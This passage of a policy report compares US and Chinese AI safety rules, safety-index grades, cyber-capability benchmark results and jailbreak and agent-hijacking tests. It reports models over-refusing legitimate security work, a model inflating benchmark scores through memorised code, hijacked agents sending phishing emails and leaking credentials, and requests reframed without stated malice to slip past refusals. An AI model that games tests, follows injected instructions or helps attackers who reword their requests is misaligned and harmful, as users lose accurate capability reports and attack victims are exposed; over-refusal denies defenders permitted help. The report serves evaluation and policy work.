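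SB 53 could in principle turn such promises into legal duties, since a large developer must comply with its published framework. But Anthropic says it addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily have legal consequences in California. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

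### China's filing system and its content standard

China Media Project explains that a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before legally launching it in China. The 2024 predecessor to the current rules, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (available from AGORA), required providers to submit a safety assessment with the filing. No American state regulator has comparable power to block a launch.

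The current national standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, marks it as a recommended standard. In practice a company would be unwise to ignore it, because its stated purposes include supporting the filing process. It lists 31 risks in five groups:

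- eight under "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven harms to other people's rights, such as their privacy or health
- two failures, inaccuracy and unreliability, in services such as medicine or critical infrastructure

No item in the standard mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. A tester could put instructions for a weapon under terrorism or national security, but the standard does not require anyone to look for such instructions.

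An annex "for reference" describes how to test for these risks. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, and the provider can distribute the rest as it likes. The eight risks under socialist core values get at least 400 questions, while the seven harms to other people's rights get at least 140. China Media Project argues that the standard puts the regime's political security first, and these quotas are better evidence for that than the order of the list.

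The Chinese annex requires at least 90% of sampled answers to be free of all 31 risks. A model can therefore pass with prohibited content in one answer out of ten, which would be a very loose limit for anything that helps someone make a weapon. SB 53 sets no pass rate. The annex also calls for at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, and the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and beliefs. A company is not supposed to pass by training its model to avoid these subjects altogether.

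The 90% rule applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. On that reading, a company cannot use a filter around the model to make up for the model's failures, so it has to train acceptable political answers into the weights. If it then publishes the weights that it filed, users abroad get a model with that training. The standard also requires companies to check users' prompts for keywords, employ monitoring staff and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal material, but these measures are part of the Chinese service and do not come with the weights.

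The standard also requires providers to regularly inspect their models for backdoors and watch for malicious inputs such as injection attacks. Providers do this checking themselves and are not required to publish what they find.

How strictly companies follow these requirements is uncertain. In a note on the State Administration for Market Regulation standard, its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that regulators can enforce the more stringent parts, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release models quickly. The standard lists DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud among the organisations that drafted it, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

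### China's voluntary frameworks

Other Chinese documents discuss the risks the standard leaves out. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025, covers cyberattacks, help with biological and other weapons, and loss of control. It guides later standards but has no penalties. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a frontier risk framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. It sets "red lines" that a model must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, in areas including cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. This is probably the closest Chinese equivalent to OpenAI's framework, but it does not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or Z.ai.

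Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments in December 2024 that proposed a testing system for new models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought the commitments showed a surprising agreement between American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards. China Media Project is sceptical because ten of the signatories also contributed to the content standard, which it considers a better guide to what they mean by safety. Singer may still be right about the developers, even if China Media Project is right about the state, because a company could sincerely worry about biological weapons while its compliance staff work mainly on political content.

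Whether a company has signed a safety pledge is weak evidence of what it does in practice. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, also joined the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and so promised to publish a safety framework. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute reported that the company had not published one.

China's binding rules may soon cover more. Ding and Anderson report that in early November 2026 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, said the commission was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines, and that the country intends to build security measures into model development. The new standards would close the largest gaps in the Chinese rules if they named cyber and biological risks and applied to published weights as well as services, but the announcement does not establish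 that they will.

| | SB 53 | Anthropic's policy (v3.4) | OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | China's content standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | No | No | No | Yes |
| Everyday consumer harm | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cyber | Only catastrophic attacks without human oversight | No threshold | Yes | Not named |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, mainly as sabotage | Partly, through self-improvement | Not named |
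| Open-weight release | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Anthropic's own models only | OpenAI's own models only | Only if someone offers the model as a public service |
| Who enforces it | California's Attorney General | Anthropic | OpenAI | CAC, through filing |

### Whether the rules reach Chinese open weights

SB 53 defines deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying, so publishing weights counts. Its definitions don't mention where a developer is based. As written, the law would give a Chinese company that released a large enough model in California the same duties as OpenAI.

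SB 53 probably covers no Chinese model released as of 20 October 2026, because none was thought to have crossed its training threshold of 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk (2026) reports estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, that put the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Outside estimates of training compute are uncertain, but these would have to be about five times too low for any of the models to qualify. The New York and Illinois laws borrow heavily from SB 53 and probably don't cover these models either.

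A model trained with little computing can still be dangerous. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, and they often use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of a large model works on any given piece of text. This saves computing, so the training total understates how capable the model is. Distillation widens that gap, because SB 53's definition does not mention the computing used to train the model a developer distils from. China's draft export catalogue adds a size threshold of two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already exceed.

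California's legislators acknowledged in their findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

The threshold applies to American developers too. Amazon's revenue is well above the law's minimum, but whether SB 53 covers Ergo depends on how much computing Amazon used to train it. If the total is below 10^26 operations, Amazon has no more duties under the law for Ergo than Moonshot has for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a buyer comparing these two open models should not treat the law as an advantage of the American one.

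The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of a Chinese model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold, would have to test the model adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk.

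European law, but not American state law, probably covers the largest Chinese models. However, they would fall below the European threshold if estimates of their training compute were twice the true figure. Many smaller Chinese models presumably fall below both thresholds. Collecting a fine from a company with no European office may also be difficult.

China's filing rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so an American company that hosts GLM-5.2 for customers in Chicago does not have to file under them.

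None of these rules does much about an open-weight model after its release. Someone who downloads a model and removes its refusals is not a "frontier developer" under SB 53 unless they use an enormous amount of computing power themselves. The original developer must report a serious incident only after discovering it, and may never learn of one that happens on someone else's servers.

### How outside reviewers grade the developers

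The best-known independent scoring that covers both countries is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas, from tests of dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Five companies also answered a questionnaire, and Z.ai was the only Chinese one. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas for an overall score on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

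| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US parent | C | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
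| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies average about 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of just over one grade point. Without Anthropic and OpenAI, the gap falls to about 0.6, which gives some support to the claim on *Nathan Goes to China* that these two companies account for much of the difference. The American companies range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice the gap between the national averages.

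The gap also depends heavily on what the reviewers were grading. Converting the letter grades for safety frameworks back into points gives the American companies a lead of about 1.5 points. For current harms, which covers safety benchmarks, safeguards and incidents, the lead is only about 0.1, and Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than Meta. Much of the measured difference between the countries is therefore in what companies have written down.

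This does not mean that Chinese models resist misuse as well as American ones. The benchmarks mostly test ordinary harmful requests, and the same area also covers lawsuits and military work, which count against several American companies. With only three Chinese companies in the sample, one grade can also move their average a lot. Moonshot is not in the index, so Kimi K3 is not covered.

Chinese law may even have raised the Chinese scores. The institute gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by what American companies usually publish. It concluded that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. SaferAI also rates published safety frameworks, but the index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, so agreement between the two would be weak confirmation.

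The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. It did not try to grade how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely publish that information. A detailed policy still gives outsiders something to check. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Nobody could identify an equivalent lapse at DeepSeek, because it has published no framework to measure its conduct against.

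Companies can also act more safely than the documents suggest, so a review of written policies alone can miss some safeguards. Z.ai had no published framework when it delayed GLM-5.3's weights, and Tencent cut the cyber functions of its Hy4 model while the export restrictions were still a draft.

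## Measurements of cyber capability in US and Chinese models

A capability test measures what a model could do if nothing stopped it. For cyberattacks, the best comparison of US and Chinese models is the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), published on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model, but much worse than the leading American models. The assessment used ExploitBench, which measures one difficult skill, and "The Last Ones", which simulates a whole attack.

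### ExploitBench and "The Last Ones"

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, or exploit. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. V8 runs code from the pages a person visits, so a serious flaw in it can let a malicious website attack the visitor's computer. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that later fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It is in the position of an attacker who studies a published fix to attack people who have not installed it yet.

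CAISI grades each exploit against 16 milestones. The early ones include running the faulty code and making V8 crash. Later ones require the model to read and write memory that a web page should not be able to reach, and to control which instructions the program executes next. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target.

The benchmark's rules, described in *ExploitBench* (2026), make a lucky result unlikely. The exploit must be a single script that works without reading or writing files. The grader runs it several times with V8's memory arranged differently each time, so a script that relies on finding something at a fixed address will fail.

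A model's score is the percentage of milestones it reaches across all the tasks, not the percentage of attacks that succeed, so a model that crashes V8 every time but gets no further still earns some credit.

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing login details and moving between machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testers, and condenses the record of its earlier work so that it can keep going for a long time. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments in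 which models process text.

### Kimi K3's results

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models scored about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The article suggests distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the top of the scale, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. K3 could do part of the work of building a browser exploit, but a skilled person would have had to finish it.

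CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2, dated two weeks earlier, gives the model 21.4% on the same benchmark, with an error of 0.9 points. The agencies do not explain the three-point difference, which may come from small changes in how they ran the test. A difference of that size between reports therefore means little, but the gap between 32% and 76% is far too large for such changes to explain.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, which raised its average, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15. The two most reliable American models completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten.

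K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The result does show that the model can sometimes carry out a long attack without human help. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

### CAISI's combined scale

CAISI also combines results from several benchmarks into a single number for each model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. A statistician who has the exam results of many students can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI does this with models and tasks. If a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *d* on the published scale, the chance that the model solves the task is

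p = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − a)/400))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. Its odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are then 1. A model 400 points lower has a tenth of those odds, which is a chance of 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

| Chance that the stronger model solves a task | Model 200 points lower | Model 400 points lower |
|---|---|---|
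| 90% | 74% | 47% |
| 50% | 24% | 9% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |

A model rated 400 points below another therefore completes just over half as many easy tasks and only a small fraction as many hard ones. This matters for cyberattacks because hard tasks, such as taking over a browser, can do the most damage.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model's cyber ability, which is only roughly true. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench (57.2% to 40.7%) but lost on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles (65.6% to 70.5%). The choice of benchmarks can therefore affect which model ranks higher. This is a particular problem for Kimi K3, whose position on the scale comes from ExploitBench alone and so has a wider margin of error than the other models' positions.

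### How far behind the Chinese models are

People often express the gap in months. To do this, testers find an earlier closed model with about the same ability as the open one, then count the months between the two releases.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had similar cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. The estimate comes from the combined scale, which draws on several benchmarks.

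UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test individual skills, such as finding flaws or breaking encryption. GLM-5.2 again performed about as well as Opus 4.6, at all four difficulty levels, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. CAISI and UK AISI used largely different tasks, so their agreement on Opus 4.6 makes the four-month figure fairly reliable for individual skills. The evidence is most limited for the hardest work, since only eight of the 70 tasks are at expert level.

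The upper figure comes from cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 465*, thinks the wider gap on ranges fits a pattern in which open models look strong on the surface but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the range results are consistent with his view.

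A third estimate measures the lag from the first time a model completed one of UK AISI's full attack simulations. Mythos Preview, a restricted model, did so in April 2026, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second. Anyone could download Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, so less than four months passed before a model with this ability was openly available.

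This is the least reliable of the three estimates because it depends on single successes. A model that completes the attack 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts, so K3 could easily have missed the milestone by bad luck. Models that reach the milestone can also differ in skill. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, twice in ten attempts, which is hardly distinguishable from K3's one. But in CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which involves writing browser exploits, GPT-5.5 and the stronger Mythos Preview, both April models, scored higher than K3 did three months later, in July.

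Ability can also differ greatly when the lag is short. GLM-5.2 was four months behind when it was released, yet Mythos Preview scored well over twice as high on ExploitBench. Closed models improved very quickly between February and April, and GLM-5.2 resembled the models from before that jump. UK AISI cautioned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jump.

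The eight-month gap in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* is for general ability, which includes mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking. UK AISI's five-month gap for the same model covers only cyber tasks, so the two figures measure different things and do not conflict.

### Whether the gap is national

All three lags compare Chinese open models with American closed ones, so they can't separate the effect of national origin from that of release method. In December 2025, CAISI published a better-matched comparison of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

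| Model | Country and release | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US, closed | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Opus 4 | US, closed | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| gpt-oss | US, open | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China, open | 50.5% | 40.0% |

CVE-Bench and Cybench are two older tests of hacking ability. The Chinese open model scored about eight points higher than gpt-oss, the American open model, on one test and about ten points lower on the other. Neither country's open model had a clear advantage, and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 scored well above both on each test. Two open models are too few for a firm conclusion, and gpt-oss was not the best model OpenAI could build. Still, the result suggests that much of the apparent national gap in 2025 existed because American companies kept their strongest models closed.

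### GLM-5.3 and newer models

GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to make a jump like the one in April. Z.ai reported that the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* notes that the company achieved this by expanding the later stages of training while keeping the same underlying model. Z.ai announced the two models only two months apart. A published model's score is therefore a poor guide to what its weights could do after more training, though few attackers could afford training on that scale.

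Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. According to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real. Mythos 5 did better at exploiting flaws. It scored 78.0% on ExploitBench, and in a timed test of building attacks it completed 247 tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 completed 130. These figures, which nobody had independently verified at the time, suggest that Z.ai had caught up at finding flaws but was still far behind at exploiting them.

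Anthropic then ran its own tests, comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the April model, rather than with Mythos 5 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is well within chance. On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed at all of them.

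Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such models, so it has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. Other evidence supports its finding. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, so GLM-5.3 lagged that April model by four to five months. CAISI also tested GLM-5.3 and put it around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

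The table collects the ExploitBench scores. Those from different testers are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Release | Score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | China, open | 21.4% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | China, open | 24% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | China, open | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 | US, closed | 38.1% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | US, closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | China, open | 54.4% | Z.ai |
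| Mythos Preview | US, restricted | 57.2% | CAISI |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | US, closed | about 76% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | US, restricted | 78.0% | Z.ai |

The gap is again wider on longer attacks. The security research firm Irregular tests models on simulated attacks with several dependent stages. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages but completed none of the attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, built its own connections between parts of the network, and repaired its scripts when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model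 result of 12 out of 12. The sets of scenarios were not identical, so the exact ratio between the scores means little, but the difference is large.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the high scores. It planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and examined the successful runs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of those successes. A model that remembers the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this would not help it find a flaw that was there from the start. Sometimes the recalled code only confirmed what the model had already worked out. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so recall probably inflates scores in both countries, though it is unclear whether it does so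 equally.

No comparable government results appear to be available for Amazon's Ergo or Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3's scores are a poor guide to K3.1 Pro's performance because Moonshot reportedly reduced the newer model's offensive cyber ability.

### Objections to the tests

The American models ran without their system-level safeguards in the capability tests. This was the right choice for measuring ability, since a classifier that blocks a task would make the model look incapable of it. But it means the American models' scores overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks, so its scores are closer to what the public gets. The gap for members of the public is therefore probably much smaller than the measured gap of 76% to 32%.

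Token limits may understate the open models' capabilities. Under a limit of 100 million tokens, every model can use the same amount of text, but at different costs. UK AISI estimates that a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Opus run would cover nearly two runs with GLM-5.2 or about 70 with V4-Pro. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

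More tokens would not necessarily change the ranking. When UK AISI ran all 96 of its short tasks and raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, each open model still matched the same closed ones. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Extra tokens do little for a model that can't work out the next step. Extra attempts probably help more, especially for a model such as K3 that succeeds only occasionally.

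In a real network, though, each extra attempt gives defenders another chance to detect the attacker. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure a route to the database existed. If K3's success rate is 10%, seven attempts give it about an even chance of completing the attack. A company with competent security staff might notice the first failed attempt and shut the attacker out before the second. The lack of defenders affects every model's score, but it may inflate the scores of less reliable models more, because they need more attempts. Other environments are harder even without defenders. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, no model had completed "Cooling Tower", the institute's simulation of an industrial control system.

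Developers may also train their models to do well on public benchmarks such as ExploitBench. Clark suspects this happened with Kimi K3, though he was writing about its general results. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that could not have been in its training data, even though the two had similar cyber ability. But GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's own cyber tasks, so tuning to public tests probably explains little of its cyber performance.

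### From capability to risk

The risk from a capable model also depends on who can use it for an attack, what help they need and how well the target is protected.

An open-weight model can be too large for some attackers to run privately. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone occupy 2.8 terabytes, so running K3 privately requires many specialised chips. A well-funded group could manage this, but most petty criminals would have to rent the model from a host that can monitor them and close their accounts, which gives K3 some of the protection of a closed model.

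Smaller models weaken that protection. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. Kumari reports that the model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. The model removes most of the labour for someone who knows which flaws to choose and how to check the result, as the researcher presumably did. A novice might have needed much more time or failed.

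The harm from such an exploit also depends on how quickly people install updates. Every flaw in ExploitBench already has a fix, so exploits for these flaws don't work against an up-to-date browser. The lag between closed and open models matters because it gives defenders time to use the stronger models first. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models became widely available. A four-month lag is much safer if software companies fix those flaws within that time and their customers install the fixes, and neither step depends on which country the later model comes from.

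## Tests of refusal, jailbreak resistance and agent hijacking

A capable model is of little use to an attacker if it refuses to help, so testers also measure how often models comply. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with three closed American models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4) and gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. R1-0528 was the most secure of the DeepSeek models, but with a common jailbreak it still responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

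### DeepSeek against four American models

CAISI also tried to hijack agents in a simulated environment. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login credentials.

DeepSeek's models had high failure rates in absolute terms as well as relative to American models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives V3.1's rate for sending phishing emails as 48%.

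Published accounts of the jailbreak results differ slightly. Ticong gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the American models, probably because CAISI used several models and sets of requests. Just Security notes that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. These differences are minor compared with the gap of more than 80 percentage points between the two countries' models.

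The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But testers outside government found a similar weakness in DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro, which they accessed through the company's own service. The model blocked every direct harmful request but complied with 98 to 100% of them under attack (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The way CAISI ran the models is therefore unlikely to explain DeepSeek's poor result.

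Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that CAISI blurred the difference between DeepSeek's own service, which sends prompts to servers in China, and a local copy, which does not. The objection is fair against any suggestion that downloaded weights send data to China, but it does little to weaken the jailbreak result, because downloading a model does not strengthen its refusals.

### The American open-weight model

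gpt-oss is the most informative American model in this comparison because it has open weights, as DeepSeek's models do. NIST gives only a combined figure of 8% for the four American models. If that is a simple average, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused everything. The range of 5 to 12% that Ticong reports suggests a much lower rate.

On that reading, the gap between R1-0528 and gpt-oss was at least 62 percentage points, although both have open weights. If CAISI included gpt-oss in the average, then open release alone did not cause DeepSeek's result. We can't make a similar calculation for hijacking, because NIST compares DeepSeek there with "U.S. frontier models", a group that may exclude gpt-oss.

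This comparison covers only one pair of models. OpenAI and DeepSeek differ in budget, experience and training methods as well as nationality, so the gap could be specific to DeepSeek. If Chinese origin were the main cause, models from other Chinese developers should have similar results.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better, refusing most requests with or without a jailbreak in CAISI's July 2026 assessment. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive cyber activity, such as sabotage or evading common defences, and gave each a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. For each model, it used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreak also tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so an attacker might have learned less from a jailbroken answer than from one obtained by asking plainly.

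With only 30 requests, each one changes the compliance rate by more than three percentage points. CAISI also used only one jailbreak per model, but a patient attacker could try all 30 jailbreaks on every request. GLM-5.2 is therefore probably less resistant than its score suggests. Still, it appeared more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models in the assessment, which were tested under the same limits.

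GLM-5.2 was much less cautious when nobody mentioned a crime. CAISI gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, the browser-exploit benchmark, and counted how many messages, up to 300, it completed before the model or a filter stopped the work. GLM-5.2 never refused, but ten tasks are too few to show that it never would. A model that refuses a quarter of such tasks has about a 6% chance of refusing none of ten.

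Kimi K3 was similarly willing to attempt exploit development and offensive operations, and its safeguards did not prevent it from doing so, according to UK AISI / CAISI. But the American models ran without their system-level safeguards in that assessment, so it provides no refusal rate for their public versions and doesn't show how much more willing K3 was than those versions.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the detail was correct. A confident wrong answer would also raise the score, so the result is good evidence of weaker refusals but less direct evidence of useful help.

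### Stated malice and neutral tasks

The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, the nonprofit that compared it with closed American models. Dual-use work can serve research or an attack. SaferAI's result appears to contradict CAISI's because the testers asked for different things.

| Tester | How it ran GLM-5.2 | What it asked for | Result |
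|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Weights alone | 30 cyber requests with a stated malicious purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI | Weights alone | 10 exploit-development tasks | Refused none |
| SaferAI | Z.ai's own service | Offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks without malicious framing | Refused none |

CAISI saw refusals when the user declared a bad purpose. Without such a declaration, neither tester saw any refusals of cyber work.

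GLM-5.2 would probably refuse to help a man break into a hospital's payroll system if he said he wanted to demand a ransom, because a model can learn to recognise a harmful purpose stated in a request. It would probably help him if he didn't mention the ransom and instead gave it a faulty program and asked for proof that someone could exploit the flaw. Security engineers ask for this as part of their work, and nothing in his message would distinguish him from them.

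Refusals of this kind may stop a careless or inexperienced attacker, but they offer little protection against a competent one, who has no reason to reveal a criminal purpose. The ten exploit tasks are therefore more relevant to serious cyberattacks than the 30 malicious requests, although the requests produced the more reassuring result.

SaferAI's result is in one respect worse for Z.ai than CAISI's, because the filters Z.ai applies to its own service evidently did not block this work. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish testing it.

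Opus 4.7's caution would also obstruct a defender who made the same technical request. Hugging Face's engineers had this problem with several closed models in July 2026. A company that controls access can reduce the problem by treating customers differently, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A developer that publishes weights can't check who uses each copy, so it has to choose one level of caution for both attackers and defenders.

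Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has similar weaknesses. Help Net Security reports that it refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in Irregular's tests. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

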